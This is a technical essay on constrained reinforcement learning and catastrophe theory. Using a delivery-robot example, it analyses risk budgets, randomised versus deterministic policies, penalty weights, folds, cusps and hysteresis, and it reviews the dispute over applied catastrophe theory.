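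Denardo and colleagues also show that the same occupation measure results from drawing one of at most K + 1 deterministic policies at the start and keeping to it. They can order these policies so that each differs from the next in only one state. The probabilities for the initial draw generally differ from those for choosing an action afresh at each visit to a state. Suppose a robot makes ten discounted visits to the depot gate per shift if it always takes one action there, and two if it always takes the other. If it draws one of the two actions with equal probability at the start of each shift and keeps to it, it averages five discounted uses of the first action and one of the second per shift. To match the same proportions, a robot that chooses afresh at each visit must take the first action with probability 5/6.

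### The robot under a budget

If the robot can draw a route at random for each shift, its best policies look like this:

| Risk budget d | Best policy | Reward | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | half A, half B | 7.5 | 30 |
| 0.1 | always B | 9 | 30 just below, 5 just above |
| 0.25 | half B, half C | 9.75 | 5 |
| 0.4 | always C | 10.5 | 5 just below, 0 just above |
| 0.5 | always C | 10.5 | 0 |

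Route D has 0.25 incidents and earns 9.3. A half-and-half mixture of B and C averages the same number of incidents and earns 0.45 more, so the robot never needs D.

For a budget d between 0.1 and 0.4, the agent takes route C on a fraction (d − 0.1)/0.3 of its shifts. Raising the budget by one per cent, from 0.25 to 0.2525, increases that share from 50 to 50.8 per cent and expected incidents by one per cent. People tend to expect this kind of proportional response from a small adjustment.

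Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2006), in *Robustness of policies in constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that CMDPs in general behave this way. If the designer takes an optimal policy for one budget and changes only the probabilities of actions it already uses, the new policy is optimal for a budget equal to its new safety cost. With one budget and one randomising state, the designer only has to adjust a single probability as d changes, until that probability reaches 0 or 1. The proof uses the optimality conditions for linear programs, under which the agent uses only actions that are best given a set of dual variables. Changing the probabilities of those actions doesn't affect the dual variables or which actions are best, so the conditions still hold.

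When the probability reaches 0 or 1, the budget is at a breakpoint, and the agent begins to mix a different pair of strategies. It rarely uses the new strategy at first. At d = 0.11, the robot drives route C on one shift in 30, so somebody who watched ten shifts would have a 71 per cent chance of never seeing it on that route.

The multiplier changes abruptly at the same points. It is the slope of the best attainable reward plotted against the budget, which is 30 up to d = 0.1, 5 from there to 0.4, and 0 beyond. Cutting the budget from 0.11 to 0.10 loses 0.05 points of reward, but cutting it from 0.10 to 0.09 loses 0.3. An operator who uses the first cut to predict the loss from the second will underestimate it by a factor of six.

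The multipliers 30 and 5 are also the breakpoints for the penalty weight λ in the penalty version of the problem. Every budget between 0 and 0.1 corresponds to a weight of 30, and weights between 5 and 30 all correspond to a budget of 0.1. Tuning a weight to meet a given budget is awkward because, for most budgets, the required weight is exactly at a breakpoint.

### Why no fixed penalty weight produces the mixture

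At d = 0.25, the multiplier is 5. If the designer sets the penalty weight to 5, routes B and C and every mixture of them score 8.5. The training method may return either route or any mixture, with anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 incidents. On either side of 5, only one of the two routes is best. The multiplier gives the correct reward, 8.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 9.75, but does not identify the policy that earns it.

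The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári gives a two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent starts in a left or a right state, and only its first action counts. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 point of reward and 1 point on a second score. In the left state, it can stay and earn nothing on either, or move right and earn 1 point of reward but lose 1 point on the second score. The constraint requires the expected second score to be at least zero.

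Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and stays there with probability p. Its expected reward is 1 − 0.75p, and its expected second score is 0.75p − 0.5. The constraint requires p to be at least 2/3, and reward falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 2/3, with a reward of 0.5. The only deterministic policy that meets the constraint is to stay on the left, which earns 0.25.

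If the designer instead adds the second score to the reward with weight λ, the total is

1 − 0.5λ + 0.75(λ − 1)p.

For λ below 1, the best p is 0, which violates the constraint. For λ above 1, the best p is 1, which wastes half of the available reward. At exactly 1, all values of p tie, so no weight λ makes p = 2/3 the unique best choice.

A deterministic policy can also fail altogether. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing with equal probability each time gives exactly a third in each place. A deterministic policy without memory always leaves the base for the same region,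 so it can't spend enough time in the other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the penalty weights while the robot operates, so that the robot alternates between strategies in the right proportions.

Uncertainty about the environment weakens the connection further. A designer who doesn't know the exact transition probabilities might require the agent to meet its budget under the worst of several possible models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) contains a small example with this requirement, in which even the best multiplier gives a higher reward than any policy can earn within the budget. This discrepancy, called a duality gap, disappears when the possible models are identical.

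### A mixture is a lottery

At d = 0.25, half of the shifts have 0.1 expected incidents and the other half have 0.4, so the budget holds only on average over the draws. People who live along route C face the higher figure whenever the robot takes that route. If the city required every shift to stay within 0.25, the robot could not use C, and D would become its best route.

The linear program also does not constrain how often the agent makes the draw. A company could draw a route each morning, or draw once before launch and install the result permanently in every robot. Both procedures have an expected safety cost of 0.25 per shift. With the single draw, however, the fleet has a 50 per cent chance of causing 0.4 incidents per shift for as long as it operates, and its long-run average will not be the 0.25 that made the procedure acceptable.

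Randomness can also be confined to the early part of a run. In *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz prove that a CMDP with a feasible policy has an optimal policy that stops randomising and follows a fixed rule after some step. In *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010), Iyer and Hemachandra improve the algorithm for finding such policies by analysing how the optimal policy changes with the budget.

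### If the agent may not randomise

Many designers want to avoid randomness. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári notes that random decisions are hard to explain and account for, although carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would at least make them reproducible.

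A robot that must keep to one route takes route A for risk budgets below 0.1, B from 0.1, D from 0.25 and C from 0.4. Its reward jumps at each switch, from 6 to 9, then to 9.3 and then to 10.5. Route D is now the best choice over a wide range of budgets, but a designer who searched for strategies by trying different penalty weights would never find it.

The two routes do not score equally at these jumps. Raising the budget by about one per cent, from 0.398 to 0.402, moves the robot from D to C and increases its incidents by 60 per cent. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.099 moves the robot from B to A and cuts its reward by a third. However abruptly the robot switches, its expected incidents stay within the operator's chosen limit, which a penalty weight cannot ensure.

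Finding the best deterministic policy is also much harder. McMahan notes that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With two constraints, even deciding whether any deterministic policy is acceptable is NP-hard. Szepesvári explains why using a tour of N cities. The agent earns 1 point each time it leaves its home city. Its discounted total equals 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it returns home every N steps, which means it visits every other city exactly once in between. Two constraints, one setting a minimum and the other a maximum, require the total to equal this number. Satisfying both therefore means finding a round trip through all the cities, a famously difficult problem.

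McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that respects the budget and earns a reward within a chosen error of the best. It does this by minimising the safety cost of reaching a required reward, passing a rounded reward requirement from each state to the next. Even a small error in reward can result in a different strategy. If the designer accepts an error of 0.3, the algorithm may return B at a budget where D is best, and the robot's incidents will be 0.1 instead of 0.25.

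The jumps can disappear again if the agent's state varies continuously. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on a theorem by Feinberg and Alexei Piunovskiy that deterministic policies are sufficient in CMDPs with continuous states and actions. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) studies when deterministic policies are sufficient. The important condition is that no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after a transition.

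The robot could then use an incidental detail, such as its battery reading, in place of a coin. Suppose the reading each morning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and affects neither reward nor incidents. The rule "drive C if the reading is above 50, otherwise B" is deterministic and has an expected safety cost of 0.25. Raising the budget by one per cent lowers the cutoff to about 49.2. The robot's overall behaviour hardly changes, although it now drives C instead of B on mornings with readings between 49.2 and 50.

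### At the edge of what is possible

A gradual change in behaviour can still be steep. Suppose the city closes route A and the robot's only alternative to B is the crawling route, with 1 point of reward and 0.099 incidents. Cutting the budget by one per cent, from 0.1 to 0.099, takes the robot from always driving B to always crawling, and its reward falls from 9 to 1. The change is continuous, since a budget of 0.0995 gives half of each, but the multiplier λ is 8,000. If the crawling route closes too, any budget below 0.1 leaves the robot with no acceptable policy. A training method that raises λ whenever the budget is exceeded would then keep raising it for ever.

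The usual way to exclude such cases is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly under every budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume it for their guarantees. The size of the margin limits how steep the response can be. If a policy stays under the budget by a margin m and earns G less than the best policy, the multiplier just below the budget is at most G/m, because each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. With route A available at d = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 and the difference in reward is 3, so the multiplier is at most 30. With only the crawling route, the margin is 0.001 and the limit rises to 8,000.

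A budget of zero never satisfies Slater's condition, since no policy can have a negative number of incidents. Suppose the budget is zero and engineers build a tunnel that earns 12 points per shift with no incidents. The robot always takes the tunnel. If the tunnel turns out to have one incident per million shifts, the robot has to return to route A, and its reward drops from 12 to 6. Randomising does not help, because even rare use of the tunnel exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.001, the robot could have kept using the tunnel as before.

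Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, studied discontinuities of this kind in CMDPs under small changes to costs, transition probabilities and the discount factor, and gave conditions that rule them out. *Singularly perturbed linear programs* (2016) describes a related theorem for linear programs in general. Under Slater's condition and two further assumptions, solving the original problem gives the right limit for slightly altered versions of it.

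### Changing the discount factor or the starting point

A discounted safety cost gives later incidents less weight, so changing γ also changes what the budget allows. Suppose a strategy always causes one incident after 50 steps. With γ = 0.9, the incident adds 0.005 to the safety cost. With γ = 0.99, it adds 0.61. Suppose also that this strategy earns more than an incident-free alternative at every γ and that the budget is 0.1. The agent can use the strategy in every run when γ is below about 0.955. At γ = 0.96, it can use it in 77 per cent of runs, and at 0.99 in 17 per cent. If the agent can't randomise, it has to give up the strategy once γ passes about 0.955.

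*Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) gives conditions under which the best attainable value changes continuously with γ. It also shows that, as γ approaches 1, the optimal values and policies approach those for a problem that uses the long-run average per step. Altman, Tidball and colleagues extend such results to environments where an agent can become permanently confined to one of several separate regions.

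In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal for all starting states, but under a risk budget the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. In Szepesvári's example, the agent can always move right if it starts on the left at most half of the time. If it starts there 75 per cent of the time, it has to stay with probability 2/3, and if it always starts there, it always has to stay. The best reward falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the percentage rises from 50 to 100, but a deterministic agent loses half of its reward as soon as the percentage passes 50.

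Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, demonstrate the problem with a simulated pendulum hinged at the surface of a pool. The agent has to balance the pendulum upright while limiting its time under water and the energy used. They computed the optimal policy for starts near the upright position and tested it on 100 random mixtures of starting states. It stayed within its budgets and close to the best reward in only 33 per cent of them. Balancing from an upright start takes little energy, so the policy could waste energy in positions it rarely reached and still stay within budget. When the pendulum started in those positions more often, the same policy exceeded its energy budget. The policy computed for a uniform mixture of starts met both criteria in 51 per cent of the mixtures.

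An operator can check for this without solving the problem again. Solving the linear program also produces a value for each state and a multiplier for each budget, and Tercan and Ozay prove that these give an upper limit on the best reward from any other mixture of starts. The operator can compare this limit with the existing policy's reward to see whether the policy is still good enough. In 100 randomly generated CMDPs, the median overestimate was at most 0.3 per cent. For the pendulum, the check took 0.03 seconds, while solving the problem again for every mixture took about 16 minutes.

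### Limits on failure probability and tail risk

A cap on the probability of failure behaves like a risk budget if the agent can pick a strategy at random at the start of each run and keep to it. For example, choosing with equal probability between a strategy that fails in 2 per cent of runs and one that fails in 10 per cent gives an overall failure rate of 6 per cent. The cap can stop behaving like a budget when failure depends on a running total and the agent chooses at random again at each step without tracking that total.

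Suppose a robot makes two trips per shift and chooses between two streets for each. The first street always causes 1 unit of damage. The second causes 2 units with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. A shift fails if total damage exceeds 2. A robot that always takes the first street never fails, because its total damage is exactly 2. One that always takes the second fails only if both trips cause damage, which happens in 1 per cent of shifts. A robot that chooses a street at random for each trip uses both streets in half of its shifts, and a tenth of those shifts fail. Its overall failure rate is 5.25 per cent.

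With a cap of 2 per cent, both pure strategies are acceptable but the half-and-half policy is not. The set of acceptable policies is no longer convex (it doesn't contain everything between its members), so a linear program over the old states can't describe it. The robot still switches abruptly, even though it randomises. If p is the probability of taking the second street, the failure rate is 0.2p − 0.19p². When the second street earns more, the best policy uses the largest acceptable p, which falls from 1 to about 0.047 when the cap is lowered from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

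The robot can avoid this jump by picking one street at random for each shift, or by remembering how much damage it has done. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) takes the second approach and adds the accumulated cost to the state. Whether a run fails then depends only on its final state, so the failure probability is again an expected value and the problem regains its linear structure, though with many more states. However, McMahan notes that computing even an approximately optimal deterministic policy under a cap on failure probability is provably intractable.

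Even when the agent draws once per run, a lottery between strategies can break a tail-risk limit that each strategy meets. A common measure of tail risk is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall. At the 10 per cent level, it is the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. Suppose one strategy always costs 5, and another costs 50 in 1 per cent of runs and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 5. In a half-and-half lottery between them, the worst tenth of runs consists of a few that cost 50 and many that cost 5, so the CVaR is 7.25, which exceeds a limit of 5 that each strategy meets on its own.

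*A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) gives the general property that expected shortfall is concave under mixing, so a mixture's tail risk is at least the weighted average of its components' tail risks. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies a CVaR limit to the cost of each step, weighted by the occupation measure. It rewrites the limit to require that some value of an auxiliary number t satisfies a linear constraint. Each t allows a convex set of occupation measures, but the union of these sets need not be convex. In the example with costs of 5 and 50, t is the cost above which a run counts as bad. The first strategy passes with t = 5 and the second with t = 0, but no value of t works for the lottery.

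*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) notes that this concavity helps to prove that risk-averse MDPs have optimal policies without randomisation. An agent that simply minimises CVaR gains nothing from a lottery, because the lottery's CVaR is never below that of its best component. It can therefore keep to one strategy until another becomes better, as it would under a penalty weight.

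## What kinds of switch do singularity and bifurcation theory allow?

When a strategy can vary continuously, as a robot's speed can, adjusting one number typically produces only two kinds of jump. At a Maxwell point, two well-separated strategies are equally good, and an agent that always takes the best one switches between them. At a fold point, a locally best strategy disappears, and an agent that was following it has to switch to another. Adjusting a second number as well adds the cusp, where a jump shrinks to nothing and gives way to gradual change.

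### From a list of routes to a range of speeds

Suppose a robot on a fixed route chooses its speed v in metres per second. Each shift, it earns 8v − v² points and has 0.1v² incidents, so under a penalty weight λ it maximises 8v − v² − 0.1λv². The best speed is v = 40/(10 + λ), where the slope of this score is zero. At λ = 30 the robot drives at 1 metre per second, and raising λ by one per cent slows it by about 0.7 per cent. Each speed is a strategy, so the robot has infinitely many strategies, and its best speed changes smoothly with λ, without breakpoints.

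A critical point is a strategy at which the slope of the score is zero in every direction. Peaks are critical points, and so are valleys and level inflections. If R(x) is the reward of strategy x and C(x) its safety cost, the critical points of R(x) − λC(x) satisfy R′(x) = λC′(x). Differentiating this condition shows how fast a critical point moves as λ changes:

dx/dλ = C′(x) / (R″(x) − λC″(x)).

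The denominator is the curvature of the score. As long as it isn't zero, the critical point moves smoothly. A critical point with zero curvature in some direction is degenerate, and the formula does not apply there. A peak away from any limit on the strategy can therefore disappear only by first becoming degenerate. *Metrics of positive scalar curvature and generalised Morse functions, part II* (2009) states more generally that the number of critical points in a continuous family of functions cannot change while they all stay non-degenerate. Critical points appear and cancel in pairs.

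### Why one number gives only folds and Maxwell points

Mathematicians usually minimise V = −(R − λC) instead of maximising the score, so a locally best strategy is the bottom of a valley. A degenerate critical point has V′ = 0 and V″ = 0. With one strategy variable x and one adjustable number λ, these are two equations in two unknowns, which typically hold at isolated points called folds. Requiring V‴ = 0 as well gives three equations in two unknowns, which typically have no solution. A second adjustable number adds a third unknown, so all three equations can hold at isolated points, called cusps.

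The codimension of an event is how many numbers one has to adjust to reach it. A fold has codimension one and a cusp has codimension two. A Maxwell point has codimension one, like a fold, because it requires only that V(x₁) = V(x₂) for two separate valleys. A three-way tie has codimension two. Among the delivery robot's four routes, for example, D joins the tie between B and C at λ = 5 only if D's reward is exactly 9.75.

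A normal form is the simplest formula that a smooth change of coordinates can give a function near a point. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) lists these normal forms: x² for an ordinary critical point, x³ for a fold, x⁴ for a cusp and x⁵ for the next in the series, the swallowtail. The list also applies to policies with many variables. By René Thom's splitting lemma, if the curvature vanishes in only one direction, suitable coordinates reduce every other direction to a squared term. A policy with a million parameters can therefore lose its local optimum at a fold, and only one combination of those parameters matters near the fold.

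"Typically" refers to structural stability, which means that a feature survives every sufficiently small change to the functions, though it may move. For example, V = x³/3 + ax has a fold at a = 0, and adding a small term εx² moves the fold to a = ε² but can't remove it. The function V = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 has a single valley that splits symmetrically into two as a rises through zero, but this split is not structurally stable. If we add the term −0.1x, one valley moves smoothly for all a, and a second appears at a fold near a = 0.41. A model with one adjustable number and a symmetrical split therefore depends on a symmetry that real problems rarely have.

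A consequence of the classification, noted in *Classification of Singularities and Bifurcations of Critical Points of Even Functions* (2012), is that extreme points (minima and maxima) do not degenerate in generic one-parameter families. At a fold, the function looks like x³, which has no minimum, so the strategy stops being locally best at the same parameter value where it becomes degenerate.

According to *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003), Hassler Whitney discovered the fold and the cusp in 1955 and showed that smooth maps between planar surfaces have no other structurally stable singularities. Thom extended the list to seven types for systems with up to four adjustable parameters. He called these elementary catastrophes, where "catastrophe" means only a sudden jump.

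### The cusp

The standard function for the cusp is

V = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx.

Its critical points satisfy x³ − ax − b = 0, and they are degenerate when 3x² = a. Putting x = ±√(a/3) into the cubic gives b = ∓2(a/3)^(3/2), or

4a³ = 27b².

This curve of folds has two branches that meet in a sharp point at a = b = 0. V has two valleys between the branches and one outside them. On the half-line where b = 0 and a is positive, V is symmetrical and its two valleys are equally deep, so this half-line is the Maxwell line.

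When a = 3 and b rises slowly from −3, an agent that always takes the lowest point of V switches from x = −√3 to x = +√3 at b = 0. An agent that only makes small improvements stays in the left-hand valley, because every small step away from its floor increases V. The valley becomes shallower until, at b = 2, its floor merges with the ridge at x = −1 and the agent slides to x = 2. If b then falls, the agent stays in the right-hand valley until b = −2, where it moves from x = 1 to x = −2. Switching at different values of b on the way up and on the way down is called hysteresis.

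*Catastrophe Theory* (Zeeman, 1976) describes a toy that behaves this way, in which two rubber bands pull on a pivoted cardboard disk. Moving the free end of one band usually turns the disk smoothly but sometimes makes it swing round suddenly. Friction keeps the disk in its current position of least tension until that position disappears. Water ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature, which is how an agent that finds the best option overall would switch. Under special conditions, however, a liquid can stay liquid above its boiling point, and a vapour can stay a vapour below its dew point, all the way to the fold. Where a system switches therefore depends on how it searches as well as on the shape of V.

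The jump depends on the second number, a. At a = 0.75 the folds are at b = ±0.25 instead of ±2. At a = 0 there is no jump, but x is the cube root of b, so moving b from −0.001 to 0.001 moves x from −0.1 to 0.1. When a is negative, the steepest slope of x against b is 1/|a|, which is 100 at a = −0.01. An operator who tests only a few settings couldn't tell such a steep but continuous change from a jump.

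An agent can also move from one valley to the other without a jump by going round the cusp, which means lowering a below zero, raising b and then restoring a. Rosser reports that Fischer and Jammernegg (1986) found such a path in American inflation data. In their estimate, the economy jumped to high inflation in 1973–74 and again at the end of 1977, but after 1980 inflation came down gradually as the economy went round the cusp. Near the cusp, a tiny difference in b can also decide where an agent ends up. If a rises from −1 to 3, a locally improving agent finishes near x = 1.73 when b is held at 0.01, but near x = −1.73 when b is held at −0.01.

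### A penalty weight with hysteresis

Suppose a robot drives at 10 + 3x kilometres per hour, has 0.25 + 0.1x incidents per shift and earns

R(x) = 10 + 3x + 1.5x² − x⁴/4.

Its penalised score is then 10 − 0.25λ − V, where V is the cusp function with a = 3 and b = 3 − 0.1λ. Changing λ moves the point (a, b) along a straight line through the cusp diagram. The Maxwell point is at λ = 30, and the folds are at λ = 10 and λ = 50.

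| Penalty weight λ | Best speed overall | Local improver, λ lowered from 60 | Local improver, λ raised from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.7 km/h (0.04 incidents) | 3.7 km/h (0.04) | 3.7 km/h (0.04) |
| 40 | 4.4 km/h (0.06) | 4.4 km/h (0.06) | 14.6 km/h (0.40) |
| 20 | 15.6 km/h (0.44) | 5.4 km/h (0.10) | 15.6 km/h (0.44) |
| 5 | 16.2 km/h (0.46) | 16.2 km/h (0.46) | 16.2 km/h (0.46) |

At λ = 40 the locally improving robot has either 0.06 or 0.40 incidents, depending only on the earlier values of λ. If an operator lowers λ from 10.1 to 9.9, the robot's incidents rise from 0.14 to 0.45, and returning λ to 10.1 barely changes them. To make the robot slow again, the operator has to raise λ above 50 or retrain it from a slow starting point.

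The formula for breakpoints between routes still gives the Maxwell point. At λ = 30, the two best speeds differ by 10.39 points of reward and 0.346 incidents, and 10.39 ÷ 0.346 = 30. Comparing the two speeds can't locate the folds, because the folds depend on the shape of the score between those speeds.

In this example, reward alone has one peak, at about 16.3 kilometres per hour. The jump comes from the stretch between 7 and 13, where each extra kilometre per hour adds more reward than the last. A robot might face this if it were too fast for the pavement and too slow for the cycle lane. Incidents rise linearly with speed, so no penalty weight λ can make a speed in that stretch even locally best. If each extra kilometre per hour had always added less reward than the last, the best speed would have changed smoothly with λ.

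The penalised score never jumps for an agent that always picks the best strategy overall. It does jump for the local improver, because the robot had been stuck with an inferior strategy. At λ = 10 its score doubles from 6.75 to 13.5 while its incidents triple from 0.15 to 0.45, so a team that watches only the score would see a sudden improvement.

Local improvement can also break the rule that a higher penalty never makes the agent more dangerous. Suppose u measures how far a route shifts towards a park, with 0.1(u − 1)² incidents. A small shift avoids a busy crossing, but a large one leads past a playground. Let the slope of the penalised score be

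u²(3 − u) − 0.2(λ − 10)(u − 1).

At λ = 9.9 the score has a local peak near u = −0.08, with 0.12 incidents. At λ = 10.1 that peak is gone, and the only remaining one is near u = 3, with 0.40 incidents. Under the higher penalty, the robot first moves towards fewer incidents, but the score keeps rising in that direction, so it continues to a more rewarding and more dangerous route. An optimal agent would already have chosen that route at λ = 9.9, so the general rule still holds for optimal agents.

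### Limits that start or stop binding

Limits add other ways for a strategy to change. A limit is binding if the strategy lies exactly on it, as when a robot drives at the speed limit. At a well-behaved optimum, three conditions hold. Strict complementarity means every binding limit has a non-zero Lagrange multiplier, so it holds the agent back. *Sensitivity analysis for parametric nonlinear programming* (2025) defines this condition as the absence of weakly active constraints. The second-order condition rules out zero curvature in directions that stay on the binding limits. Linear independence means no binding limit's slope is a linear combination of the others' slopes.

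In 1986 Jongen, Jonker and Twilt showed that a typical smooth optimisation problem with one parameter has only five types of critical point. In *Comparing One-Parametric Schemes for Solving Mathematical Programs with Complementarity Constraints* (2025), Bouza and Quintana set out which condition fails in each type.

| Type | What fails | What it can mean for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The best speed changes smoothly |
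| 2 | Strict complementarity | A speed limit starts or stops holding the robot back |
| 3 | The second-order condition | A locally best speed disappears at a fold |
| 4 | Linear independence, with no more binding limits than variables | A range of permitted speeds appears, vanishes or joins another |
| 5 | Linear independence, with one more binding limit than variables | One limit takes over from another, or the last permitted speed disappears |

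The list covers local events only, so Maxwell points, which compare distant strategies, come on top of it.

Type 2 is often harmless. If the robot whose best speed is 40/(10 + λ) has a speed limit of 1 metre per second, it drives at the limit for λ below 30 and slows down gradually above 30. But behaviour can also jump when a limit stops binding. Suppose a robot gets a reward of v + 3v² − v³ and has 0.1v incidents, and its speed v can't be negative. For λ above 10, the penalty for creeping forward exceeds the reward, so a parked robot stays parked. Just below 10, the reward exceeds the penalty, and the robot accelerates to 2 metres per second. If λ then rises, the robot keeps moving until a fold at λ = 40, where its speed drops from 1 to 0. An agent that always chose the best speed overall would park at λ = 32.5.

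The robot's speed falls faster and faster before the fold at λ = 40, which is the sort of change that some warning signals are based on, but the robot doesn't move at all before the other jump, at λ = 10.

Type 4 can give hysteresis under a risk budget. Suppose reward rises with speed, but incidents rise from 0.05 at walking pace to 0.3 at jogging pace, where the robot keeps overtaking people, then fall to 0.2 at cycling pace before rising again. A budget between 0.2 and 0.3 permits two separate ranges of speed. If the robot must keep to one speed, the best choice is in the fast range as soon as the budget reaches 0.2. But a slow robot that makes only small changes in speed, each within the budget, can't cross the gap until the budget reaches 0.3 and the ranges join. If the budget then falls, the robot stays in the fast range until the budget reaches 0.2. Its incidents stay within the budget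 throughout, so a check for violations would not reveal that its behaviour depends on its history.

Type 5 is the smooth counterpart of a breakpoint in the budget. The earlier robot, which earns 8v − v² and has 0.1v² incidents, shows this if it also has a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. Both limits bind at a budget of 0.225. Below 0.225, the budget determines the speed, and just below it an extra unit of budget is worth about 16.7 points. Above 0.225, the speed limit determines the speed, and extra budget is worth nothing. The speed changes continuously with the budget, with a kink at 0.225.

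Bouza and Quintana also state the theorem that justifies calling the five types "typical". If one adds a random quadratic term to the objective of any sufficiently smooth problem, and random linear terms to its objective and limits, the probability of meeting any other type is zero. Some safety rules require more than five types. A rule that must hold at every instant of a run amounts to infinitely many limits, and Weber (1998), in *On the Topology of Parametric Optimal Control*, distinguishes eight types for such problems.

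### The dispute over applied catastrophe theory

In the 1970s Zeeman applied the theory to frightened dogs, stock market crashes and prison riots, and, with C. A. Isnard, to war. In the war model, the two adjustable numbers are threat and cost, and a government keeps adapting its policy to increase its public support. A threatened nation keeps making concessions until, at a fold, it suddenly declares war. Isnard and Zeeman called their examples modest and aimed only to characterise, without measurements, the points where small changes may have large effects.

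Raphael Zahler and Héctor Sussmann attacked this kind of work in *Nature* in 1977. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), Sussmann and Zahler then used the war model to argue that the catastrophes merely restate that discontinuities exist, without explaining behaviour. They expanded the case to a hundred pages in *Catastrophe theory as applied to the social and biological sciences* (1978).

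Rosser's history of the dispute covers several objections. Most models were purely qualitative, and some that used data measured the wrong things. In modelling a 1972 riot at Gartree prison, for example, Zeeman measured tension by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. The theory also requires a potential, a single function that the system always moves to lower, and many social systems don't have one. Many applications used time as an adjustable parameter, which the theory doesn't allow. The elementary catastrophes are also only a small part of the possible discontinuities.

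Berry's *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977) defended the theory in *Nature* within weeks of the attack. In *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, Poston (1978) wrote that letters to the journal had pointed out many errors and misquotations in the attack, and that Zahler's *Catastrophe theory reply* (1978) contained some new ones. Thom, however, conceded in 1983 that the main criticism of the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded".

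Rosser agrees with the critics about the prison study but not about the stock market model. They called that model unscientific because it did not assume that all traders have rational expectations, but economists now often drop that assumption. The critics also argued that no fitted surface can be verified, since some surface fits any set of points. Rosser rejects this argument because it would rule out every nonlinear statistical model.

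The objection about the missing potential is weaker for an artificial agent, because its designer specifies the penalised score. If λ is fixed and training follows the slope of the score, the potential exists. It no longer exists if training also adjusts λ by feedback. The strategy x then changes at the rate R′(x) − λC′(x), and λ changes at the rate C(x) − d. For both rates to be slopes of one function, the derivative of the first with respect to λ would have to equal the derivative of the second with respect to x. These derivatives are −C′(x) and C′(x), so they are equal only where C′(x) = 0. A system with this feedback can cycle, which the elementary catastrophes do not cover.

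The charge of merely restating a discontinuity applies to some recent work on AI. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a dangerous jump with the fold V = x³ − αx and concludes that, near the threshold, the probability of extreme damage is essentially the probability of crossing it. Perrier leaves open what α represents, suggesting computing power, "agenticness" and the strength of an attack, among other things. The mathematics is also inconsistent, because the proof assumes that the system's new state grows without limit just past the threshold, but the stable state in this fold is at √(α/3), which is close to zero there. That state exists only for positive α, so raising α creates a stable state, whereas the model requires one to disappear.

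### Do finite decision problems fit the smooth theory?

The linear program for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has flat sides and sharp corners rather than a smooth landscape. Every local optimum of a linear program is global, so an agent that could improve its occupation measure directly in small steps would never get stuck at an inferior strategy and would show no hysteresis. Hysteresis needs something that makes the problem nonconvex or prevents mixing, such as a commitment to a single route or a neural network that can represent only some policies. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained agents show it.

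The breakpoints for a penalty weight don't belong to any of the five types. When routes B and C tie at λ = 5, every mixture of them is a critical point, so the critical points fill a segment, which doesn't happen in a typical smooth problem. Bouza and Quintana warn that the theorem about typical problems does not carry over directly to problems with a special structure. The theorem relies on a random quadratic term, which would make a linear program nonlinear.

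Adding a curved term worth at most 0.03 points, out of a score of about 8.5, can turn the tie into either a gradual change or a switch with hysteresis. Let p be the share of shifts on which the robot drives C instead of B. If the term is −0.03p², perhaps because complaints along C grow faster than traffic does, the best share rises gradually from 0 to 1 as λ falls from 5 to 4.8. If the term is +0.03p², perhaps because the robot gets better at C with practice, there is hysteresis. A robot that improves its score locally switches from B to C when λ falls to 5, but switches back only when λ rises to 5.2. The overall best choice changes at 5.1. The entropy bonus smooths the switch because it curves the score in the same direction as the −0.03p² term.

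*One-parametric linear–quadratic optimization problems* (2001) finds that only three of the five types occur generically when the objective is quadratic and the limits are linear. Günzel's *Stationary Point Sets* (2012) seems to contradict this by proving that convex quadratic problems with linear limits already contain every local shape that a set of stationary points can typically have. But Günzel's comparison treats a curve that turns back (a fold) as the same shape as one that doesn't. The difference matters to an operator because behaviour jumps at a fold instead of changing gradually. A strictly convex problem can't have a fold, because it has only one solution for each parameter value.

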